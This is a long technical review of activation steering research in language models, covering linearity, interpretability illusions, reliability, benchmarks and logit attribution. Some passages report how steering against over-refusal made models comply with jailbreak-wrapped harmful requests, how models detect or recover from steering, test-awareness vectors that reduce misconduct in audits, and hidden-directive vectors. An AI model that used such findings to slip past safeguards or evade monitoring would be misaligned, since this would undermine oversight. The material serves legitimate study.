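Starting from zero, adding the first vector gives scores of 1, 0 and 0 for the three behaviours. Adding the second gives 0, 1 and 0. Adding both gives 0, 0 and 1, so the two original behaviours vanish and a new one appears. Doubling the first vector gives 2, 0 and 1, so the third behaviour appears alongside the first. The vectors add linearly in the residual stream, and only the next layer's response is nonlinear. Hewitt found vectors that behave like this in frozen language models by searching with gradient descent.

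An obvious objection is that such a search can find regions of activation space that the model's activations never normally reach. Hewitt doesn't accept that averaged vectors are more natural than trained ones, and replies that the trained ones steer better. He accepts that it may be possible to formalise the distinction in a way that excludes his examples, and invites anyone who thinks it matters to do so.

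How well a vector steers seems irrelevant here, because a vector could control a model perfectly by a route that the model never otherwise uses. Better tests would be whether the model's ordinary states vary along the vector and whether the steered state stays within that range. Both are measurable. A difference-of-means vector passes the first test almost by construction, because it is the average difference between two sets of ordinary states, but it could still fail the second if the steering strength is large. A trained vector might pass or fail either test.

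Hewitt also grants that his examples don't rule out truly linear directions, and says only that researchers shouldn't rely on linearity. His examples support this modest claim. They show that an effect at one strength isn't enough to tell whether the desperation vector, for example, works in the same way as his trained ones, though they don't show that it does.

### The subspace illusion

An earlier dispute shows how an intervention can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. In subspace patching, a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction with its value from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

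$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Only the third unit passes the number from the input to the output.

Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the patch had replaced the stored number. The difference between the two inputs along this direction comes entirely from the disconnected unit, but the patch also switches on the dormant unit.

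Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary task. They trained a direction in the eighth MLP's neuron activations so that patching it would reverse the model's information about which name came first. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. An MLP in this model turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, patching reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream reduced it by 140.7% before a similar removal and 127.5% after. The residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every later component takes the stream as input, so few of its directions can be entirely disconnected from the model's output.

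Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the method for training such directions, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that these are facts about the geometry of representations and not illusions. They apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the number. They find that the unit loses 80% of its effect, so the test would wrongly reject it.

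The 80% figure comes from leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. The remaining part has the full effect when it is scaled back to length 1, as a patch along a direction requires. But the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also has its full effect after scaling, so the test accepts both directions. Without scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't work in this network. It should be more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the activations can affect the output instead of just one.

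Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this signal, so one that moves the logit difference halfway is significant even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this is bound to find a direction that works on that pair, and that a direction should have to work on examples it wasn't trained on. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to steering vectors.

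The small network also helps clarify the word "natural". The difference of means between inputs of 5 and 1 is $(4, 0, 4)$. It includes the useless first unit but leaves out the dormant one, which has the same value for both inputs. A vector trained to raise the output as much as possible for its length would be proportional to $(0, 2, 1)$, and four fifths of its effect would go through the dormant unit. So a difference of means may include a lot that has no effect, and a trained vector may work through something the model never uses.

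### Evidence that strengthens the inference

Ablation in unsteered runs is the most important addition, since it tests whether the model uses the direction for B in the first place. It can also distinguish between vectors that steer equally well. In the toy model, the ordinary state after the last layer is $(2, 1, 1)$, which gives an unscaled Mary-minus-John difference of 3. Removing the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ lowers the difference by 4, while removing $(1, 0, 5)$ lowers it by only 0.54. For refusal, there is evidence from both steering and ablation. Mishra and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that can induce or suppress refusal. Self-repair can hide part of an ablation's effect, so a weak result is harder to interpret than a strong one.

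Testing a range of strengths guards against being misled by vectors like Hewitt's. The behaviour should change steadily over the range in which ordinary states vary, and subtracting the vector should reduce it. The change need not be proportional to the strength, because the final normalisation flattens it. A behaviour that appears only at one large strength is little evidence about the direction.

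Steering with vectors of equal length in other directions tests whether any disturbance of that size would produce the same effect. In Llama, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* measured a normalised effect of 0.824 for the intended task's vector, compared with −0.316 to 0.085 for four comparison directions, but the effect was less specific in the other model. This control doesn't detect confounds. Gao and colleagues' vectors far outperformed random ones but still followed the letter. A stricter control uses vectors made in the same way for another concept, as in the Mythos Preview audit.

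Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that a vector represents the concept if the methods could have gone wrong in different ways. A difference of means and a probe built from the same multiple-choice prompts could both pick up the answer letter C instead of the concept. If vectors from prompts with shuffled answer letters, from stories and from free-form answers all agreed, that would be much harder to explain without the concept.

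A newer kind of evidence is text that activates the vector. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take in a vector and write such text. They call the trained copy a MAEM, for "maximally-activating example metamodel". During reinforcement learning, it earns a higher reward the more closely its text $x$ aligns the original model's activations with the vector:

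$$s(v, x) = \max_t\, \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the state at token $t$. Anyone can check the result by running the original model on the text, whereas a verbal description of a vector needs a judge.

In a test of the method, another language model read eight texts for each steering vector and had to choose the vector's concept from ten candidates. The MAEM had not been trained on any steering vectors.

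| Texts shown to the judge | Difference-of-means vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Best matches in a corpus of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Written by the model under steering | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Real examples of the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0% | 4.0% |

This supports the third premise in a way that steering can't, because it shows that ordinary text about C moves the model's states towards $v$. It also weakens the view that trained vectors are alien to the model, since most of them were also activated by recognisable texts. The difference-of-means vectors did better on text that activates them than on text they produce, while the trained vectors did about equally well on both. This is roughly what we would expect if averaging captures what the inputs have in common and training captures what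 changes the output.

However, a vector that was half concept and half confound would probably pass a test that only requires choosing among ten concepts, so a researcher should read the texts as well as score them. For the NormBank vectors, this would show whether the texts described social expectations or were simply likely to be followed by "C". A failure to find text is also hard to interpret. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted triggers in a model, and their MAEM identified themes such as "violin" in 69% of samples but never identified a three-digit code. Texts that activate a vector also show only when it is present, and not what the model does with it.

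### The conclusion that survives

If a difference-of-means vector $v$ for a concept C increases a behavior B in free-form text, over a range of moderate strengths and by more than comparison vectors do, we can reasonably conclude that something that varies with C in the examples can cause B in this model, and that $v$ overlaps with it. This could be C itself, a part of C, or another property that happened to accompany C in every pair. The experiment doesn't show that $v$ is the model's own direction for C, or that B ordinarily arises this way.

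If removing $v$ also lowers behavior B in unsteered runs, the model probably uses something along $v$ for B, at least on the prompts tested. If the text that activates $v$ is also clearly about concept C and not about an obvious confound, C is the best available name for what the model uses. For the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the weaker conclusion would be that something overlapping with the test-awareness vectors reduces some misconduct, which is worth knowing even if it is partly general suspicion.

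## How reliable and how specific steering is

Researchers usually report a steering effect as an average over many prompts, which can hide prompts where the vector had the opposite effect. If a vector raises the Mary-minus-John logit difference by 3 on two prompts and lowers it by 1.5 on a third, the average change is still +1.5. The average also doesn't show whether the vector made the model worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic.

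It helps to keep three measures apart. Efficacy is how much the target behaviour changes on average. Reliability is how consistently it changes across inputs, including whether it ever reverses. Specificity is how little else changes. For a multiple-choice question $x$ where answer $y^+$ shows the behaviour and $y^-$ doesn't, the first two come from the same quantity:

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-), \qquad \Delta m(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m(x)$$

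The average of $\Delta m$ measures efficacy, and the share of prompts on which $\Delta m$ is negative measures unreliability. Specificity needs separate tests because $\Delta m$ measures the effect on only two tokens.

### Inputs that steer backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early broad test of steering in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about a model's personality and opinions, and used them to steer two chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For every behaviour, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and on several datasets this happened for nearly half of the inputs.

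Part of the variation in steering's effect came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the training examples so that "A" and "B" (or "Yes" and "No") stood for the target behaviour equally often. That should keep any consistent difference between the two labels out of the vector, yet on some datasets the same vector worked much better when the target answer was "B", and on others when it was "A". Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one label wouldn't remove this bias, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. On other datasets, the answer format explained little and most of the variation remained unexplained.

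The vectors generalised fairly well to prompts with added instructions for or against the behaviour, though their effect was usually smaller. They generalised best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Some datasets were easy to steer in both of Tan's models and others were hard in both, which suggests that reliability depends partly on the examples themselves. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, dated June 2025 and posted in February 2026, gives a longer account. Steering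 had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test prompts, and the share varied from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose training activations had high directional agreement and high separability. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. For the three Mary-and-John pairs that gave the toy vector $(1, 0, 1)$, the cosines are 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89, which average 0.90. Separability is the distance between the positive and negative examples along the steering direction, relative to their spread. If the two groups' averages lie at 1 and −1, the groups hardly overlap when each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but overlap heavily when it is 2.

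The activation differences between paired examples agree with each other much less in real data than in the toy pairs, even when steering works well. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The average projection of the differences onto the steering direction equals the steering vector's length, so if the differences have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is roughly 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

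Some of the link between agreement among the differences and effect size comes from averaging. Differences that disagree partly cancel, so the average vector is shorter and moves the state less when added without rescaling. Braun and colleagues mostly added the vectors this way, at a strength of 1. The link with reversals is more informative, because shortening a vector doesn't normally change the sign of its effect.

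Higher agreement doesn't by itself make a vector better. Braun's thesis compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions made the differences agree much more closely, but no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. This is likely because an instruction repeated in every positive prompt is itself a consistent confound.

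Steering vectors made from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Their success was strongly correlated across datasets but only loosely across individual questions, where some pairs of prompt types had a negative correlation. So two vectors can work equally well on average and still fail on different inputs.

In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and measured steerability as the slope of the average $m$ against steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

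$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and each trace is the sum of one group of examples' variances over all dimensions. For the toy pairs, the squared length of $\mu$ is 2 and the total variance is 0.78, so the ratio is about 2.6.

| Predictor | Correlation with steerability, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
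| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily random projections separate the groups) | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Across all the models, the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76, so the ratio explained about 58% of the variance. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between datasets, so the ratio can also help a researcher choose a layer for a given dataset. The rank correlation after this adjustment was weaker, at 0.56. Because the ratio's numerator is the vector's squared length, longer vectors may again explain part of the result.

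To find out why the ratio works, they generated artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. This would explain the results on real models, but the artificial data assume that each concept has a single true direction. For a real concept, a low ratio may mean that no such direction exists, rather than that noise has made it hard to estimate.

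### Thirty-six models

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, but they tested only two models. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences between models too.

Two of the methods make a vector from prompts that demonstrate a task, as Postmus and Abreu did for antonyms and capitals. The vector then takes the place of the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole residual state from a prompt with examples. It replaces the state in the new prompt, so using one is closer to activation patching than to steering. The table shows how many combinations of model and task recovered a given share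 of the accuracy that five examples produced.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The third method, DoLa, compares the logit-lens predictions of an early layer with those of the final layer and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two, without adding a vector. It clearly improved truthfulness in the first Llama model, the model used in the original DoLa experiments, but had little effect on most of the ten models in the new test and made a few worse.

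The range of settings searched matters as much as the success rates. In one Mistral model, the function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The original settings for a model of that size use 2 or 16 heads. A researcher who used only those settings would have concluded that the model has no such vector.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

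*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, and each has 144 short texts as training data. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and another language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

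The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For each steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half. They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, using AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

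| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, three methods | 0.615–0.741 | — |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
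| Vector trained only to steer | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting easily outperformed the other methods, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for difference of means hardly changed. The best and worst steering methods both used trained vectors, so training a vector doesn't guarantee that it will steer well. Autoencoders did poorly partly because of their labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe particular tokens rather than broader ideas.

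Later work improved steering scores but left the overall conclusion mostly unchanged. In "Improved Representation Steering for Language Models" (2025), some of the same researchers trained vectors on preferences between answers, which substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. Autoencoders also do much better when researchers choose features by their effect on the output.

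The ranking also depends on the task. AxBench asks a model to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into answers about something else. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) used several of the same methods to stop models refusing harmless requests, and linear probes did about as well as the difference of means. AxBench's ranking therefore doesn't mean that probe directions can't steer.

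AxBench gives a strong reason to try prompting first when the goal is to control a model. The result matters less for interpretability, because a successful prompt doesn't show which internal direction produced the change.

### Side effects that ordinary checks miss

Goyal and Daumé mainly studied specificity, which they divide into three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour. Robustness specificity means that it also preserves the related behaviour on unusual inputs, including ones designed to break it.

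Goyal and Daumé mainly studied over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play, because it resembles a dangerous one. A good intervention would make the model answer these requests and still refuse the dangerous ones. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The steering worked by the usual standards in nearly every case, as the models answered more harmless requests, kept their general abilities and still refused most plainly harmful requests.

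With every method, steering still made every model more likely to comply with harmful requests that came with jailbreak text, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. This happened even when the researchers had built the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The published version also reports a similar loss of robustness when models are steered to stop adding claims that their source text doesn't support.

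This seems to happen because jailbreak text moves a harmful request's activations closer to those of harmless requests. A vector that helps a model comply with requests in that region will also help it comply with a disguised harmful request. Without jailbreak text, harmful and harmless requests are far enough apart that the problem doesn't appear.

Specificity is always relative to the inputs tested, which matters for measurement as well as safety. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, testing general knowledge and fluency wouldn't reveal whether inhibiting the test-awareness vectors also made the model less suspicious overall.

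### Whether capable models will resist

All these figures come from models well behind the best ones of late 2026, and steering may become harder as models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 online essay, argues that steering works only within a range of strengths. If the steering is too weak, the model recovers from it, and if it is too strong, the model becomes incoherent. This range could shrink to nothing if better models recover more easily.

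The essay tested this by asking Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector came from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. As its strength increased, the models were also checked on five simple coding questions. Smaller models began to answer "owl" while they could still write code, but the largest became incoherent before answering "owl". On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that changed the answer without making the model incoherent also narrowed with size.

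This is weak evidence for a general limit. The vectors came from single pairs of words, which is about the noisiest way to make one, and a well-known fact may be unusually hard to change by steering. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. One reader, who steers models by changing their weights instead of their activations, reported no clear decline in steering's effect across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. In 2026, Anthropic's vectors for test awareness also changed the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, though only moderately.

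In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of recovery. They asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them with an unrelated autoencoder feature, such as one for body positions during a question about probability. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. It did so with some success in 3.8% of about 4,900 trials, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. In 7,892 trials without steering, the models never restarted.

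The restart is mostly a response to the text the model has already produced. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. So steering makes recovery harder, and the model can detect the error without detecting the steering vector.

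It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With the vector still active, the model's continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after on-topic text of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. But the comparison probably favours the model's own corrections, because the researchers count a recovery only if the later attempt was better than the first.

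The study counts only explicit restarts, so the true rate of recovery could be higher. It also can't separate the effects of size and training. An earlier study by Ali and colleagues (2025) found that difference-of-means steering became less effective in larger Llama 2 models. That fits the essay's prediction, although explicit restarts are too rare to explain much of any such decline.

A model might also detect the steering vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8% of injections. Afterwards, the best one detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, named 71.2% of them correctly, and had no false positives on inputs without an injection. The ability was narrow, as one trained model detected most vectors that pointed in nearly the same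 direction as a difference of means, but only about 1% of those from principal component analysis.

Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. At high strengths, the original models often produced nonsense, which doesn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning also damaged some models' general abilities and safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that learned to detect steering another way would respond.

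The evidence for resistance justifies checking each new model, but it doesn't show that steering is about to fail. Since recovery depends largely on the model reading its own steered text, a researcher can mostly avoid recovery by measuring the logits of the first answer token. This measurement reveals less about how the model behaves in longer answers.

### When a failure to steer is evidence of absence

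If a researcher adds a vector for a concept and sees no change, that is evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The evidence is stronger if the method usually works when the concept is present. Suppose the researcher starts with even odds, and the method would appear to work 5% of the time even if the concept were absent. If it works for 60% of concepts that are present, a failure lowers the probability of presence from 50% to 30%. If it works for 95%, a failure lowers the probability to 5%. The first case is more realistic, because about half of function vectors fall short of 90% recovery even after a long search.

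When steering fails, other evidence can show directly that the model still has the concept or ability. Da Silva and colleagues could check for this on every task, because they compared each vector's results with the model's accuracy when it saw examples. If a model can give antonyms after five examples, it must compute something that produces them, so a vector that fails to produce antonyms is the wrong vector or is in the wrong place. A researcher should also ask the model about a concept in words before concluding that the model lacks it.

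Successful detection is a weaker check. In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered badly, so information can be readable even when steering fails. However, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, close to the probes' 0.940, so much of what the probes detected could have been vocabulary. Separating the training examples is even weaker evidence. Braun found directions that fully separated the positive and negative examples of a hard-to-steer dataset, but he used 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, where some direction will separate almost any two groups of that size.

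The geometric predictors help to interpret a failure. If the differences point in many directions and the signal-to-noise ratio is low, the vector is probably a poor estimate, and its failure is weak evidence about the model. The failure is more informative if the ratio is high, the vector has no effect at any reasonable layer or strength, and a vector made in the same way for a similar concept works in the same model. In that case, the examples clearly differ along the direction, but the model doesn't seem to use it for the behaviour under test. This is evidence against a causal role for the direction, though the model may still represent the concept in some other form.

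A steering vector with an average effect near zero may still have large effects on individual prompts. For example, a vector that raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. In Tan and colleagues' results, some of the least steerable datasets had two clusters of inputs, and in some cases steering moved one cluster in the wrong direction. Plotting $\Delta m$ for each prompt would distinguish a vector with mixed effects from one that does nothing, and sorting the prompts by answer letter or wording might show what the effect depends on.

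## Whether a component's logit attribution predicts its steering effect

The signal-to-noise ratio and the other geometric predictors of steering require contrasting examples. Direct logit attribution would be a simpler predictor, because it requires only the vector and the unembedding. If a feature's vector has a large dot product with the unembedding vector for "green", we would expect adding it to make the model output "green" and subtracting it to make "green" less likely. How well this holds depends mostly on how much of the model runs after the edit.

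### Why depth matters

If a researcher adds $\alpha v$ after the last layer, the logit of token $t$ changes by $\alpha\, v \cdot u_t$ before the final normalisation. This is the same dot product that gives an attribution, so prediction and effect agree exactly, apart from the change in scale. If the researcher adds the vector earlier, later layers respond to it as well. To first order, and at a single position,

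$$\Delta\text{logit}_t \approx \alpha\, v \cdot u_t + \alpha\, (Mv) \cdot u_t$$

where $M$ is the part of the Jacobian that runs through the later layers. Attribution supplies only the first term. The second is usually smaller near the output, where few layers remain.

In the toy model, one later layer adds the third coordinate to the first. The table shows the effects of adding three different vectors before that layer.

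| Vector | Attribution, Mary minus John | Steering effect, before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The vectors $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$ have the same attribution, but one has twice the predicted effect and the other has none. The vector $(0, 0, 1)$ has zero attribution, but adding it still favours "Mary". If the researcher added the vectors after the layer that copies the third coordinate, all three effects would match the attributions.

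*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives a reason to expect some agreement between logit attribution and steering effect even in earlier layers. Adding a token's unembedding vector to the last hidden state makes that token more likely, and the residual stream carries additions forward, so an earlier addition may have the same effect. The vector $(1, 0, -1)$ shows how this can fail, since a later layer may cancel the addition's effect.

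A gradient taken through the rest of the model accounts for both terms. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) defines the first-order effect of an edit as the dot product of the edit with the output's gradient, averaged over prompts. For the toy model that gradient is $(2, -1, 2)$, which gives the correct effects of 4, 0 and 2. This estimate can be wrong for a large edit, which can move the state to a point where the gradient is different. A prediction that only scales with strength also cannot describe Hewitt's vector, which produces four behaviours at four strengths.

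Readings of real steering vectors also tend to make more sense in later layers. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) multiplied two vectors for hiding a directive by the unembedding matrix. The top tokens formed a coherent set only from about layer 30 onwards, and they concerned the system prompt and strict obedience to instructions rather than the goal the model was hiding.

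*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) gives a more favourable account of early layers. It trained vectors on school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B and found programming terms at layer 2, words about checking steps at layer 17, and linking words such as "therefore" at layer 30. The paper calls the vectors highly interpretable, but programming terms are odd in a vector for school maths, and the unembedding may give misleading tokens for a layer-2 vector. The topics also came from a language model that was asked to sort each vector's top 50 tokens into explainable groups, and it would probably have found some groups in any list.

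It may be better to measure the change that the vector eventually causes in the model's final state. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured the average shift in Llama-3.1-8B's final state when trained vectors steered it at different layers. The shifts were similar for nearly every layer, but steering at the last layer produced a quite different shift. Multiplying such a shift by the unembedding includes the later layers' response to the vector, but it requires some steered runs.

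The logit lens can also help a researcher choose a layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how accessible a concept was through the unembedding at each layer and used this measure to choose where to steer. Steering at the chosen layer redirected completions in two models with about 1 and 2 billion parameters, while steering at the middle layer, where researchers are usually advised to start, did nothing. However, the tests used single-token completions, where directly changing a logit should work best.

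### An early benchmark of lenses as steering tools

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to compare readings and interventions systematically. Its 2025 revision puts the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and linear probes into one framework. Each method turns a state into readable quantities, and the researcher changes one of these quantities and maps the result back into a state. For the logit lens, the quantities are token logits, and a pseudoinverse of the unembedding maps them back. The researcher sets the chosen token's logit to a multiple of the largest logit so that it dominates.

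Bhalla and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". They scored whether the intended topic appeared and whether the text stayed coherent. The logit lens generally did better than the other methods on simple, concrete topics. They think spurious correlations hurt probes and steering vectors, and wrong feature labels hurt autoencoders. Interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better than all of the interventions.

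This test favoured the lens because a topic counted as present when the model wrote about it, and raising the logits of a topic's words directly makes the model more likely to write them. Zahedi and colleagues' later results with Gemma fit this explanation, since logit-lens directions reliably set the model's output but rarely changed what it reasoned from. Makwana's vectors from the Jacobian lens had a related weakness, and for complex behaviours they also made the model prone to hallucination.

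### Features that detect and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) asked in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* which autoencoder features have the steering effect that their top tokens predict. They took each feature's top 20 tokens from the logit lens, a list much like its top unembeds, and computed two scores.

The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in its top-20 list. A feature that activates on "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its list scores high. The output score comes from amplifying the feature by ten times the largest feature activation on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". It uses the quantity

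$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of whichever listed token now ranks highest, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in $P$ caused by the amplification. In effect, it measures whether a feature's attribution comes true under steering.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the reverse was true, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. The algebra predicts roughly this pattern, except that early features still had sensible top tokens. A coherent list of top tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that adding the feature will make the model produce them.

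Two features show the difference. One, in layer 8, has forms of "primary" as its top tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it on "She saw a" did little at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature did affect the output, but through later layers that processed it as information about the input. The other, in layer 22, has forms of "hair" as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

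Even features with high scores on both measures could behave like the "primary" one. Steering with a feature whose top token is "contact" made the model repeat "lenses". That word is lower on the feature's token list, so the feature had a good output score even though steering didn't produce its top token.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, the models produced an average of 0.5–0.6 listed tokens per continuation of up to 20 tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Depth accounts for part of the gain, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 without selection. The test is also partly circular, because the output score measures a rise in the listed tokens on one prompt and the steering test counts the same tokens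 on others.

AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the concept appears in the answer. Arad and colleagues applied their selection method to the benchmark's features for the larger Gemma model.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, new run without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
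| Autoencoder features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the published AxBench scores. Its own run without selection already scored higher than those, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Compared with that run, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept too. The selected features' average therefore covers fewer and probably easier concepts than ReFT-r1's. The paper provides good evidence for choosing features by their effect on the output, but weaker evidence that autoencoders then match trained vectors.

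### Two "green" features

Computing Arad and colleagues' output score requires intervening on every feature. In May 2026, Anthropic tested whether a feature's connections to later features could predict its steering effect without an intervention. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs.

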